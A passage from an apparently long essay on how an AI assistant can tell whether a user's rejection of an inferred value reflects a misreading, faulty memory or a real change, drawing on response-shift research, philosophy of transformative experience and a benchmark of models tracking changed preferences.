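With thousands of answers, trivial differences can make a survey fail a statistical test. Zeldovich and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each difference would change the chance of ticking a particular box, and ignored differences of up to 5%. They studied a 37-question survey that 1,390 people completed in full both three and six months after a brain injury. They concluded that no response shift had occurred, even though many participants were recovering during this period.

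The test would miss a recalibration if Nadia recalibrated every career question by the same amount, because her answers would still fit together and the factor would seem to have fallen. Sébille and colleagues note that the method assumes that only a minority of the questions have shifted, and that most people have shifted in the same direction. The test also can't always separate reprioritization from some kinds of recalibration. Failing the test doesn't always mean there was a response shift, either. In their example, patients rate their worst pain lower while their general pain stays the same. They may have got used to pain, or they may have taken painkillers that work only on acute attacks.

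Above all, the test needs many respondents. An assistant can't estimate loadings and thresholds for a single user from her two sets of answers, but it can choose questions that have stayed stable for other people.

### How often the measure moves

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 (86.7%) found at least one response shift. This share is high partly because most studies tested for many effects, and a single positive result was enough to count. Of the 4,868 effects tested, 793 (16.3%) showed a shift.

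The then-test detected recalibration in 39.2% of attempts, compared with 16.4% for methods based on the pattern of answers. We would expect this gap if some of what the then-test detects is faulty memory, but it doesn't prove that, because the two kinds of study also differed in their patients and questionnaires. The pattern-based methods detected reprioritization or reconceptualization in only 3.7% of attempts.

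When shifts occurred, they were mostly small. The review measures size by Cohen's $d$, which divides an average difference by how widely the scores vary; 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Most median values for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3, and those for the other two types rarely exceeded 0.15. These figures may be too high, because Sawatzky and colleagues could calculate sizes for only 1,130 effects, and nearly half of those had shown a shift, compared with about a sixth of all effects.

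These numbers make recalibration an unlikely explanation for the fall in Nadia's career rating from 8 to 4. But Sawatzky and colleagues caution that people in the same study may shift in opposite directions, which would make the average shift small. Individual effects ranged from zero to large. The patients were also rating their health, not their ambitions, so the review is only a rough guide to Nadia's case.

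### How twenty people explained the mismatches

In the chat study described earlier, Yun and colleagues compared the values a language model inferred from people's chats with the values those people reported. Participants answered three survey questions on each of 19 values and were instructed to answer as they were, not as they would like to be. Across the values, the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean identical ordering. Answers were most often identical on caring for people close to them (47.6%) and on personal achievement (46%). On wealth, only 22% were identical.

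Participants blamed different things for the mismatches, and some blamed the model. One had described herself to the chatbot as embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her the highest possible score for wanting to avoid being shamed by others. She gave herself a 3 out of 6 because she didn't much care what other people thought of her. Another enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot, and the model inferred a strong desire for power over people. He thought his motive was closer to curiosity.

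Others blamed the survey, or themselves. One participant preferred the model's chart to her own and admitted that she had misread some of the questions. A Korean participant thought people from her country tended to choose middle answers, and that the model's answers on her behalf were more opinionated. Another wondered whether wanting a "secure and stable" country would make her sound like a Republican.

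A historian rated caring for nature at 5, and the model gave it a 2. She thought both scores were fair, because hers reflected how much she cared about nature and the model's reflected how little she did for it. Nadia's sense of her priorities could differ from her calendar in a similar way.

None of these explanations involves a change of values, but they show that a disagreement can come from an error in the person's own account. The survey gives another reason for caution, because people's answers to the three questions on a value were not always consistent. On two of the 19 values, freedom of thought and tolerance, their consistency scores were only 0.18 and 0.29 out of a maximum of 1. The model's answers were even less consistent on wealth, with a score below zero, apparently because its answers differed for being rich, having the power that money brings and showing off wealth.

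Yun and colleagues recruited these 20 people through their own networks, and many were moving to another country or starting a degree or job. The percentages therefore aren't a good basis for estimating how often an assistant would misread someone like Nadia. The range of explanations is more useful because an assistant could ask about each one.

### Showing someone a value can change her answer

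According to *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, some participants found the model's reasons so persuasive that they revised their self-understanding while reading them, and several noticed this at the time. Yun and colleagues accept that their results may overstate how readily people would agree with an inferred value presented without reasons. The study didn't follow up with participants, so it can't show whether any of these revisions lasted.

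Experiments on choice blindness suggest that some might. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials handed them the face they had rejected as if they had picked it. When participants saw those pairs again, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that false feedback about people's political answers shifted their attitudes, and that the shift was still present a week later. The shift was larger when people had given arguments for the false answer.

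*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) is closer to Nadia's case, because the label openly comes from somebody else. It concerns advertisements that people believe a company has chosen for them based on their online behaviour. People who believed this about an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product came to see themselves as more environmentally conscious, which made them more interested in buying the product. They didn't adopt a label that had no connection to their past behaviour.

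An inferred value is usually plausible because it comes from what the person did. So when the assistant tells Nadia that she puts her career first, hearing this may make it slightly more true, or at least make her more likely to agree. A misreading she accepts in January could then influence her choices in February, and the assistant would count those choices as confirmation.

Showing a person the values an AI has inferred can also lead them to report a change that never happened. Suppose Nadia worked late for the money, and now sees a chart that ranks her career, with high confidence, as her top value last year. That doesn't fit how she feels today, and her memory of last year is vague, so she may conclude that the chart was right and she has changed. If this led one misread person in five to say "not any more", instead of one in twenty, the odds that someone who says it has really changed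 would fall from 9:1 to about 2.4:1.

The assistant can avoid part of this problem by asking for the person's account before it shows them anything. Yun and colleagues suggest that systems ask people what they think first, and that they give reasons against an inference as well as for it. Nadia's description of last year is better evidence if she gives it before she has seen the chart.

### Records from the time

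A diary entry from last March or an old message to a friend doesn't change to match what Nadia thinks today. Suppose the assistant has her permission to search her messages and finds one that says, "Staying till nine again, but the overtime covers April's rent." If people who work late for money are six times as likely to write such a message as people who put their careers first, it moves the odds in favour of misreading from 1.6 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The message is stronger evidence than her saying "never", because her current views can't have influenced what she wrote then.

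If a person once wrote that she wanted a promotion more than anything, but now sincerely insists that she never cared about it, the assistant has good reason to suspect her memory rather than its own inference.

Old records can also mislead. People write for an audience, and someone may complain to a friend about work they privately enjoy. They also leave things out, so a record that never mentions ambition is weak evidence that the person had none. A single entry written while tired on a bad evening doesn't establish a lasting priority either.

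For the period without records, the assistant can ask about particular decisions. In the first year, Nadia stayed late to process invoices but skipped a dinner with the head of her department. The assistant can ask, "What else could you have done on the night of the dinner, and what made you skip it?" This gives her something specific to remember, whereas "Did you care about your career last year?" encourages her to work backwards from what she cares about now. Her explanation may still be wrong, because people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as choice blindness shows. The most useful answers include something the assistant can check, such as whether she was paid overtime for the invoices or had asked to move the dinner to another night.

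Sébille and colleagues collect questions that researchers have used to separate the kinds of change. One is whether some things are now more or less important to the person than before. Another is whether a "good day" now means something different to her, and a third is whether she would have given the same rating at the time. If Nadia answered no to the first and yes to the second, that would suggest that the meaning of her words has changed more than her priorities have. All three questions rely on memory, so they work best alongside something she wrote at the time.

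Researchers have a more structured way to create such a record, the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life. A person names the five areas that matter most to her life and divides 100 points among them. If she repeats the exercise a year later, the change in her points directly measures reprioritization. In Sawatzky and colleagues' review, methods that let people choose their own areas found a shift in about 74% of the 31 effects tested, far more than standard questionnaires did. Some of these shifts may be artefacts. Because the points must add up to 100, if Nadia gives more to a new baby, she has to take them from something else, such as her career, even if she cares about it as much as ever. She may also leave out an area because she forgot it or because it is going well. A single person's points can also change with her mood.

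The assistant could reduce some of these problems by also asking her to rate each area separately, and by repeating the exercise after a few weeks to see how much her answers vary when nothing has happened. It didn't do this last year, so it has no such record to settle the present objection. It can still write down today's answer in her own words, with the date, before she has a reason to remember it differently.

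## Self-discovery, growth and transformative experience

The definitions of misinference and value change both refer to the value Nadia held during the calendar year. Poor memory and thin records make that value hard to determine. She may also have had no definite value that year, either because she never ranked her career against her free time or because she was halfway from one ranking to the other.

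### Did she find out, or did she change?

People often talk about their values as something they can be wrong about. A lawyer might say, "I thought I wanted to be a partner, and then I became one and hated it." She is reporting a mistaken belief about herself. One view of values takes such talk literally. Each person has a best guess about what she values and corrects it as evidence comes in, as she does her other beliefs. Much of the evidence is how things feel when she gets them.

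Feelings aren't the same as values, though, and a person can discount a feeling that has another cause. Suppose Nadia dreads working late. Before she considers the dread, she thinks there is a 30% chance that she doesn't care about her career and a 20% chance that she is ill and exhausted. For simplicity, the two are independent, either is enough to cause the dread, and nothing else could cause it. The dread raises the probability that she doesn't care about her career from 30% to 68%. If a blood test then shows that she is anaemic, the probability drops back to 30%, because the anaemia explains the dread.

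On this view, Nadia's objection means something like "I thought my career came first, but I was doing what my parents expected." The assistant misread her in the same way she had misread herself. That would explain why she might have accepted the same conclusion in January, when she understood her values no better than the assistant did.

The reply is that someone who turns away from what she used to value has changed, not discovered something about herself. A person who tastes olives for the first time and likes them has learned what they taste like, but it is hard to see what would make it true that she already liked them. A man who cared intensely about his band as a teenager, and at thirty can't remember why, need not have had a deeper value all along that more information would have revealed. He cared about the band and then stopped. If Nadia is like him, the assistant was right about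 what she valued last year.

Ordinary speech doesn't settle this, because people also say "I used to care about that, and I don't any more." The discovery view also claims less than it seems to, because it only describes how people reason about their values, and people can reason carefully about something that doesn't exist. Two people could have the same feelings and disagree about which ones revealed their values and which were side effects of tiredness, with no further fact to settle the disagreement.

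One compromise is to ask whether Nadia would have come to the same value on other paths. If almost any ordinary year with more free evenings would have led her to put them first, it makes some sense to say she found out what she valued. If it took one particular friend and a climbing wall, she acquired the value. But this test can't be quite right either. Most people who have a child come to love it, so the test would count that love as something they discovered, yet nobody says they loved the child before it existed.

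Some cases lie between discovery and change. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents who make their existing commitments more precise. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each thinks that any share for one is a loss for the other. When they think harder about why they want it, it turns out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Both can have what they care about, and neither has given up or gained a value.

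The mathematics is simple for one person. London and Mohseni use a version of decision theory in which a broad description is worth the average of the more specific ones it covers, weighted by their probability:

$$U(\text{work}) = P(\text{proud} \mid \text{work}) \, U(\text{proud}) + P(\text{dull} \mid \text{work}) \, U(\text{dull})$$

Here $U$ is how much Nadia values something, "proud" is an evening of work she is proud of, and "dull" is an evening of work that only helps her chances of promotion. If the two are equally likely and worth 10 and 2 to her, an evening of work is worth 6 on average. A free evening is worth 5, so she stays late as long as she doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of work. Once she does, she stays for work she is proud of and goes home when the work is dull, and her average evening is worth 7.5. London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions,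 an agent can expect to gain by pausing to refine her values in this way.

In this example, Nadia's late evenings fall by half. That would look like a break in her calendar, and she might reject the word "career" when the assistant shows it to her. The earlier definitions count such a refinement as a change of values, but she would probably say she had only worked out what she meant.

### When the answer makes the value

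The discovery view and the reply to it both assume that Nadia had some ranking last year. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have argued that people often have no ranking until somebody asks for one, and then construct it from whatever the question brings to mind. The best-known evidence comes from his work with Sarah Lichtenstein on pairs of bets, in which one bet offers a good chance of a small win and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the first when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the second. If they were relying on a single stored ranking, they should favor the same bet both times.

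Perhaps Nadia first ranked her career against her free time when she saw the assistant's chart. If so, the assistant was wrong to claim that she already had a ranking, but it didn't overlook a different one. Strohmaier and Messerli classify a similar case as a change. A person who opens a film streaming service probably doesn't have a preference between every two films on it. When she settles on an order, she gains preferences, and this counts as preference change even though she didn't have to give up any earlier ones.

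The assistant can test for this by asking Nadia the same thing in two ways. It could ask whether pay or free evenings matter more to her, and on another day ask how much extra pay would make up for losing a free evening. If her ranking changes with the wording, it probably isn't settled yet. Still, it is more plausible that people construct a preference when asked about two unfamiliar bets than that Nadia does so about evenings, which she has dealt with for years.

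Economists who treat preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice would find much of this dispute empty. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a strict version of this view, on which a person prefers one option to another only if she never chooses the second when both are available. Nadia chose both, so she strictly preferred neither. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this approach and treat preferences as real mental states that cause choices. People do offer their preferences as explanations of their choices, and "she prefers work" can't explain Nadia's calendar if it only redescribes it.

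In his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*, the philosopher Richard Moran points out that people can also answer a question about themselves by making up their minds. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a war, you normally think about armies and treaties, and hardly at all about yourself. Moran contrasts this with a person in therapy who accepts, on good evidence, that she resents her brother, much as she might accept a claim about a stranger, but who can't express the resentment as her own view of him.

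Nadia can take the question "What do you value?" in the same two ways. She might look back over the year and report what she finds, or she might consider what deserves her evenings and decide. If she is deciding, "That is not what I value" means something close to "I won't live like that", and the sixteen late evenings don't refute it. She may have resolved to stop after seeing those evenings on the chart.

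Ruth Chang, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses, goes further. She argues that when a person's reasons don't settle what she should do, she can put her will behind one option, which gives her a new reason for it, and that making this choice is itself what transforms her. On this account, the change point could be the moment of the objection, and the ten evenings before it would show no break, however carefully the assistant tested them. Not all philosophers accept that willing something can create or strengthen a reason for it, but even if it can't, people do sometimes change course by deciding to.

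The same sentence could therefore mean any of these:

| What Nadia is doing | What her objection tells the assistant | The assistant's old conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a discovery | She was wrong about herself, and so was the assistant. | Misreading |
| Reporting a change | Her priorities are different now. | Right about last year, now out of date |
| Refining a value | "Career" was too broad a word for what she cared about. | Roughly right, but too coarse |
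| Constructing a ranking | She has compared the two for the first time. | Claimed a ranking that didn't exist |
| Making a decision | She is committing herself to something else. | Possibly right until she spoke |

A decision is the easiest of these to check, but only afterwards. If Nadia stays late as often as before, she has broken her resolution or never made one. Construction is the most awkward for the assistant, because if she had no settled ranking last year, neither "misread" nor "changed" is quite right. An assistant limited to those two labels will sometimes record something false whichever it picks, so it also needs a way to record that she had no settled ranking.

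### Experiences that change the person who has them

Some events make a change of values likely whatever the person decides. In L. A. Paul's account, an experience that is transformative in the full sense has two effects. It is epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches a person what something is like when nothing else could have taught her. It is also personally transformative, meaning that it changes who she is, for example by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative.

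Paul opens her 2014 book with an invitation to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires may say that it is wonderful, but they now judge it as vampires. You might be disgusted by chicken blood, the accepted drink among vampires, and long for human blood instead. You can't tell in advance which preferences you would have.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's main real-life example of a transformative experience is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour, but she still learns what red looks like when she first sees it. Before she leaves the room, she doesn't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

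This causes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells a person to pick the act with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a) \, U(o_i)$$

$EU(a)$ is the expected utility of act $a$. Each $o_i$ is a possible outcome, $P(o_i \mid a)$ is its probability if she does $a$, and $U(o_i)$ is how good it would be for her. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out Paul's argument in steps that come to this:

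1. Some life decisions, including whether to have a child, may lead to an epistemically transformative experience.
2. A person can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like.
3. If she doesn't know what it will be like, she can't rationally judge how good it would be for her.
4. If she can't judge that, she can't rationally choose between an option that leads to it and one that doesn't.
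5. So she can't make these decisions rationally.

Paul restricts the argument to people who decide by imagining what life with a child would be like for them. The argument applies just as much to people who stay childless for that kind of reason. Cautious rules for choosing without probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either, because they all require utilities, which the person doesn't know. For example, a traveller who has never tasted Vegemite can't say how bad the worst slice of toast would be.

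Several philosophers deny that parenthood is so hard to foresee. Elizabeth Harman points to people who raised a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Sharadin (2015) argues that a person can rationally decide in the ordinary way if they have reasonable expectations. For instance, they can expect to be short of sleep and money, and many people already know what that feels like. Paul replies to Harman that having a child wouldn't be transformative for someone who really did know enough. This preserves the definition, but whether parenthood is transformative then depends on the parent.

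Dougherty and colleagues accept that one can't fully know beforehand what a new experience will be like, but they reject the third step because a person can estimate how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. They imagine a closet at a funfair that gives everyone who enters it an experience they have never had. All of the thousands of visitors who have gone in valued the experience greatly, so Mary, a new visitor, can reasonably expect to like it too. Likewise, people who have never been tortured know to avoid it.

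Dougherty and colleagues describe two further sources of evidence. One is other people's behaviour, which can show that they are enjoying an experience even to someone who doesn't know how it feels. The other is similar experience. For example, a childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some grounds to expect to enjoy being a parent. They also object that if Paul were right, almost no decision would be rational, because even accepting a first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood.

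Paul replies that a person who follows other people's reports isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like for her. Paul finds it bizarre that a woman who has always expected to be miserable as a mother should have a child because surveys predict that she will be happy. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing odd in this, because the surveys give the woman evidence about whether her own preferences will be satisfied, and she has used it to revise a belief that came from her imagination.

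Dougherty and colleagues seem right about the third step. Their own examples also show the real difficulty, which is that people disagree about parenthood, though everybody agrees about the closet and torture, and a person may not know which parents or non-parents she will resemble. Dougherty and colleagues call this a familiar problem of messy evidence. They also agree that changes in core preferences can make decisions hard, and trace this to problems that decision theory already had.

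### Good evidence about someone who no longer exists

An assistant doesn't have to decide whether Nadia was rational to have a baby. It has to know what a calendar from before the birth says about her afterwards. That depends on personal transformation, which survives the objections to Paul's argument. The assistant may have read the calendar correctly and still make poor predictions, because it needs to know both what she valued and how the experience changes people who valued it:

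$$P(v_{\text{after}} \mid \text{record}) = \sum_{v} P(v_{\text{after}} \mid v_{\text{before}} = v) \, P(v_{\text{before}} = v \mid \text{record})$$

Here $v_{\text{before}}$ and $v_{\text{after}}$ are what she values most before and after the birth, and the record is her calendar. The formula assumes that, once we know what she valued most before the birth, her calendar provides no further information about how she will change.

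For illustration, suppose the assistant is 95% sure that Nadia put her career first before the birth. Suppose also that, a year after their first child, 40% of people who had put career first still do, and 10% of people who hadn't now do. The probability that career still comes first for Nadia is then 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 38.5%. Even if ten more years of calendar entries made the assistant certain of her earlier value, the probability would rise only to 40%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how having a child changes people, which the assistant can't learn from her calendar.

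That information has to come from other parents, so the assistant must decide which parents are like Nadia. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of the people who go through childbirth might call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural would. Someone who doesn't know which group she belongs to can't simply rely on the 50%. For Nadia, the 40% might rise to 70% among parents who went back to work within three months. The prediction would then be 67%, but the assistant may not know in advance whether she will go back to work that soon.

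The birth of a child also raises the starting probability that a person's values have changed. If that probability rises from the earlier 5% to 30%, while the probability of a misreading stays at 20%, an objection given without explanation is more likely to reflect a change than a misreading, by three to two.

The assistant still shouldn't treat every difference after a birth as a change of values. A new parent may leave work at five only because the nursery closes at six. And if Nadia now insists that she never cared about promotion, she may be wrong, either because her memory has drifted or because she can no longer see things as she did then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this inability to that of adults who marvel that they once believed in Santa Claus.

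Other transformations are too gradual to date. Two people who meet over coffee or dinner may, after decades together, want lives that neither could have imagined at the start, though no single meeting transformed them. A test that looks for a break at a known date is poorly suited to this kind of change. It is also hard to say when an earlier conclusion about a person's values stopped being true.

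### Acting for a value one does not yet grasp

Paul suggests that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience if she chooses it to find out what it is like and who she will become. Agnes Callard objects that this gives no way to value one discovery more than another. A general wish for discovery doesn't explain why someone takes up the cello rather than skydiving.

In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Callard starts from people who are trying to acquire a particular value. Her aspiring wine lover sips a wine without yet knowing what there is to appreciate in it. The wine lover acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that points to a good she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of. Would-be parents often spend a long time learning and thinking about parenthood, so Callard thinks that even becoming a parent is less sudden than Paul suggests,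 and that the decision is part of a change already under way.

Leo, an imaginary student, signs up for a course on classical music. In his first term he goes to six concerts and dozes through parts of four. Over 30 evenings at home, he chooses an orchestral piece three times and something else 27 times. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, these choices imply that he values orchestral music 2.2 units less than his usual music. It seems safe to conclude that Leo does not value classical music.

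"Leo is coming to value classical music" fits the record equally well. Split the reward he gets from an orchestral piece, compared with his usual music, into two parts:

$$r_t = e_t + h_t$$

where $e_t$ is how much he enjoys the piece as he hears it at time $t$, and $h_t$ is the pull of what he hopes to hear in it one day. If he has no such hope, $e$ is −2.2 and $h$ is 0. If he is an aspirant, $e$ might be −3.2 and $h$ might be 1. He would then be even more bored than the student who doesn't care, and he would play exactly as many symphonies.

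Leo's reaction to boredom might separate these two, but more evenings from the first term won't. The film viewer from earlier, who is only finding out which genres she likes, should watch fewer westerns after several dull ones. An aspirant can instead take a dull concert as a sign that he isn't listening properly yet. If Leo plays the same symphony again the next day, or asks a friend what he missed, he is treating the boredom as his own shortcoming.

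A student who wants a good grade might do that too, so the best evidence comes after the exam. Suppose an aspirant has an even chance of still listening to Brahms in July, and a student who took the course for credit has one chance in twenty. Then seeing a student still listening in July multiplies the odds that he is an aspirant by ten. What he does in private is also evidence, because somebody who wants other people to think of him as a music lover will go to concerts but has little reason to listen to quartets alone at night.

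The reverse inference is weaker, because aspirants can fail, run out of time or find that the thing isn't for them. If Leo never listens again, he may still have been trying in the autumn. An assistant that stops suggesting concerts to him after the first term may never get the evidence that would have corrected it.

If Leo comes to love this music and then sees last autumn's conclusion, he may well object. "Does not enjoy it" was correct at the time, but "does not value it" is harder to judge, since he was already giving up evenings for it. On Callard's account, neither yes nor no sounds right when we ask whether he valued it, because he was acting for the value before he fully had it. If the assistant had asked him after the first term why he kept going, it could have accurately written "doesn't enjoy it yet and is working at it".

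### Growth or mere difference?

If Leo now says he has grown, the assistant might want to know whether that is more than a flattering way to say his tastes have changed. It would be some evidence of growth if he said in September that he hoped to understand this music. It would also help if he can now do things he couldn't do before, such as tell two recordings of the same sonata apart without seeing the labels or point to the passage that used to lose him, or if he still understands what bored him and can explain it to a beginner.

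A student who takes a drug that makes every sound seem sublime might also say he loves Brahms, perhaps more warmly than Leo does, but he would say the same about the hum of a refrigerator. His preferences have changed, but unlike Leo, he hears nothing new in the music. How the change happened also matters. Leo could have stopped at any time, and he kept checking whether he wanted to go on. Someone who came to love the music under pressure from a group that punished doubt might pass the listening test, but his change would be harder to call his own.

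An assistant can check all of this without any opinion about classical music. But calling the change growth, in the ordinary sense, also implies that the new value is a good one to have. A man who sets out to become a connoisseur of other people's humiliation could have a clear aim from the start, learn to notice finer details, and remain free to stop. Most people would refuse to call that growth, because they don't think there was anything there worth learning to appreciate.

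Refinement is partly an exception. When Nadia distinguishes work she is proud of from work that only leads to promotion, she does better by standards she already held, so an observer can call this an improvement without sharing her standards. When one value replaces another, the person may have had no earlier standard by which the new value is better. Aspiration is in between, since Leo wanted in advance to become someone who loves this music, although he couldn't have said exactly what that would involve.

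Approval also affects how people describe change. According to research summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people see a change as more drastic when it is negative or unwanted. The researchers' explanation is that people expect to improve, so a change for the better fits who they already think they are. When Nadia says she has outgrown her ambition and her manager says she has lost her drive, they may agree about everything she has done since January. The assistant cannot tell from either description whether her career mattered most to her last year.

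## How current AI assistants handle preferences that have changed

Before an assistant can work out why Nadia rejects an inferred value, it has to detect that its record of her may be out of date. Researchers have built several tests of this easier task, in which the assistant's old record was right and the user has since changed. Current systems often keep using the old preference, even after reading the conversation that shows the change.

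### Six months of conversation with a known answer

Nadia's assistant has to work from a history that can fit several different sequences of preferences. The same ambiguity means that nobody can label a real conversation with the correct answer, so *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated ones. A program first decides what a simulated user prefers and when those preferences change, and language models then write six months of conversations to match.

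The benchmark has 360 simulated users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns, and 4,245 multiple-choice questions. One user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she goes through a breakup and likes emotional support through stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and other life events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model has to pick the best of five replies. One reply is a vivid story about walking towards City Hall, which would have suited her in September. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day.

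The simulated user mentions the life event that changed her preference, but doesn't state the new preference in that conversation. Later conversations may reveal it. If she expressed the old preference earlier in the history, one of the five reply options fits it. A model that retains nothing she said should pick each of the four wrong replies in about 25% of its wrong answers. A model that retains her old preference but hasn't updated it should pick the outdated reply more often than that.

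Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the full history. This removes questions that a model could answer from the replies alone. A model that ignores the history should therefore score below 20%, the rate for random guessing.

### An excess of outdated answers

The November 2026 version reports results for 25 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below 20%. All 25 picked the outdated reply in more than 25% of their wrong answers, averaging 29.2%. All 25 also did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't.

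These differences are consistent but small. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most errors probably have little to do with change. The excess of outdated answers also came almost entirely from questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three models that generated the data. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of wrong answers on those questions, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on the other two sets, which is about what evenly spread errors would produce.

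In some variants of the test, a larger share of wrong answers followed the old preference. The share was 47.7% when the user had last expressed that preference no more than two weeks earlier, and 54.3% when Li and colleagues relaxed their filter to admit easier questions.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models fail to infer the change. It tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. Li and colleagues cut each history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later conversations that expressed the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user says her preference changed after the event and names the new one.

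| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Cutting the history from a typical 117,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to about 5,000 didn't help, but stating the change in preference raised accuracy by 22 points for one model and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Finding the right conversations was therefore not the main obstacle. Some of Gemini 4 Argon's gain may come from adding any sentence at all, because an irrelevant one about clearing out an email inbox also raised its accuracy by 4.6 points.

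Li and colleagues tested whether people could infer the new preference from the event. They gave three people the old preference, the user's messages about the event and the five possible values, and asked which value described the user afterwards. A majority chose the intended answer in 52 of 60 cases. These people had an easier task than the models, since being shown an old value and asked about the time after an event suggests that something changed.

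Nadia gives the assistant roughly the information that the added sentence gave these models if she says "Not any more, I'd rather have my evenings", but not if she only objects.

### Searching for a change that nobody mentioned

Assistants often read only the passages of a long history that seem most relevant to the current request, which is called retrieval. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns, chosen by shared words, similarity of meaning or date. Every way of choosing turns made all five models they tested less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%.

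In another example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a search for similar passages is likely to find her old philosophical conversations. It is less likely to find the one about her new job, which doesn't mention how she likes to discuss philosophy. Across the benchmark, searching by shared words found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size found it for 22.1%. An assistant that searched Nadia's messages for "career" would have the same trouble finding her message saying she is pregnant.

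Taking notes didn't solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were instructed to take notes on the relevant conversations, recording any preference that had changed and why, and then answered from the notes. They scored 21.5% and 42.0%, respectively, worse than when they read the conversations themselves. A model that misses a change while taking notes may leave out the detail it would later need to recognize the change.

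In *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) score each past turn by how much it raises the probability of the right answer, rather than by similarity. This score is a Bayes factor, like the one for Nadia's evenings. They train a model to select turns with high scores. With one of the two models they used to answer questions, accuracy averaged 84.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 65.6% for the best rival system. Their method includes training on examples from such benchmarks, which may explain part of the gain, and they did not test it on HorizonBench. Better retrieval probably wouldn't be enough there, since the two newer models often failed even when given the right conversations.

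### How often do events change what people want?

To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues studied how often events change real people's preferences. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated each on a seven-point scale. At the next survey, they rated the same six again.

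Of 470 planned events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% were followed by changes of at least three points in two to five of the six preference ratings. These changes averaged 3.64 points.

Some of these moves may be noise, because people don't always give the same rating twice even when nothing has happened. The appendix shows that 69.6% of events count as having changed preferences if the threshold is one point, and 6.6% do if it is four. But it doesn't estimate how often ratings would move by three points without an event. Cancelled events could provide a comparison, but Li and colleagues left them out of the calculation.

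A rough calculation shows how much noise it would take to produce the whole result. Suppose that each rating has a probability $q$ of moving three or more points for no particular reason, independently of the others. If $K$ is the number of ratings out of six that move this far, then

$$P(2 \leq K \leq 5) = \sum_{k=2}^{5} \binom{6}{k} q^k (1-q)^{6-k}$$

With $q$ at 5%, noise would make about 3% of events look as if they had changed the person's preferences. That share rises to about 11% with $q$ at 10%, and to the full 17.5% with $q$ at 13%. But if noise alone produced the 17.5%, the events counted as changing preferences would average 2.2 large moves each, and in the data they averaged 2.6. The moves cluster more than independent noise would predict, as expected if one event affects several preferences together. A few careless raters would also produce clusters, so this evidence isn't conclusive,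 but 17.5% is more likely to be too high than too low.

The study also mostly concerns everyday preferences. Its general list of 52 preferences includes spicy food, crowded places and intense exercise. Li and colleagues call seven of its 13 categories "value-based", and an item such as helping others at personal cost comes close to a value. But a change over two weeks doesn't show that a lasting priority has shifted. Someone may love the outdoors after her first camping trip, then a month later feel as she did before it. The participants kept rating these preferences in later surveys, so researchers could use the data to check how long the changes last.

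The 17.5% borrowed as the starting probability in the earlier test of Nadia's thirty evenings is probably too high for a change in what she values most. The sample was also unusual, since nearly everyone was under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

Even at face value, the figure means that about five in six events were not followed by a change of this kind. An assistant that revised its picture of a person after every event would usually be wrong. By contrast, 59% of the benchmark's questions concern preferences that did change. A model trained to do well on them could learn to infer change too readily, and might then mistake its own misreadings of Nadia for changes in her.

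### What overwriting destroys

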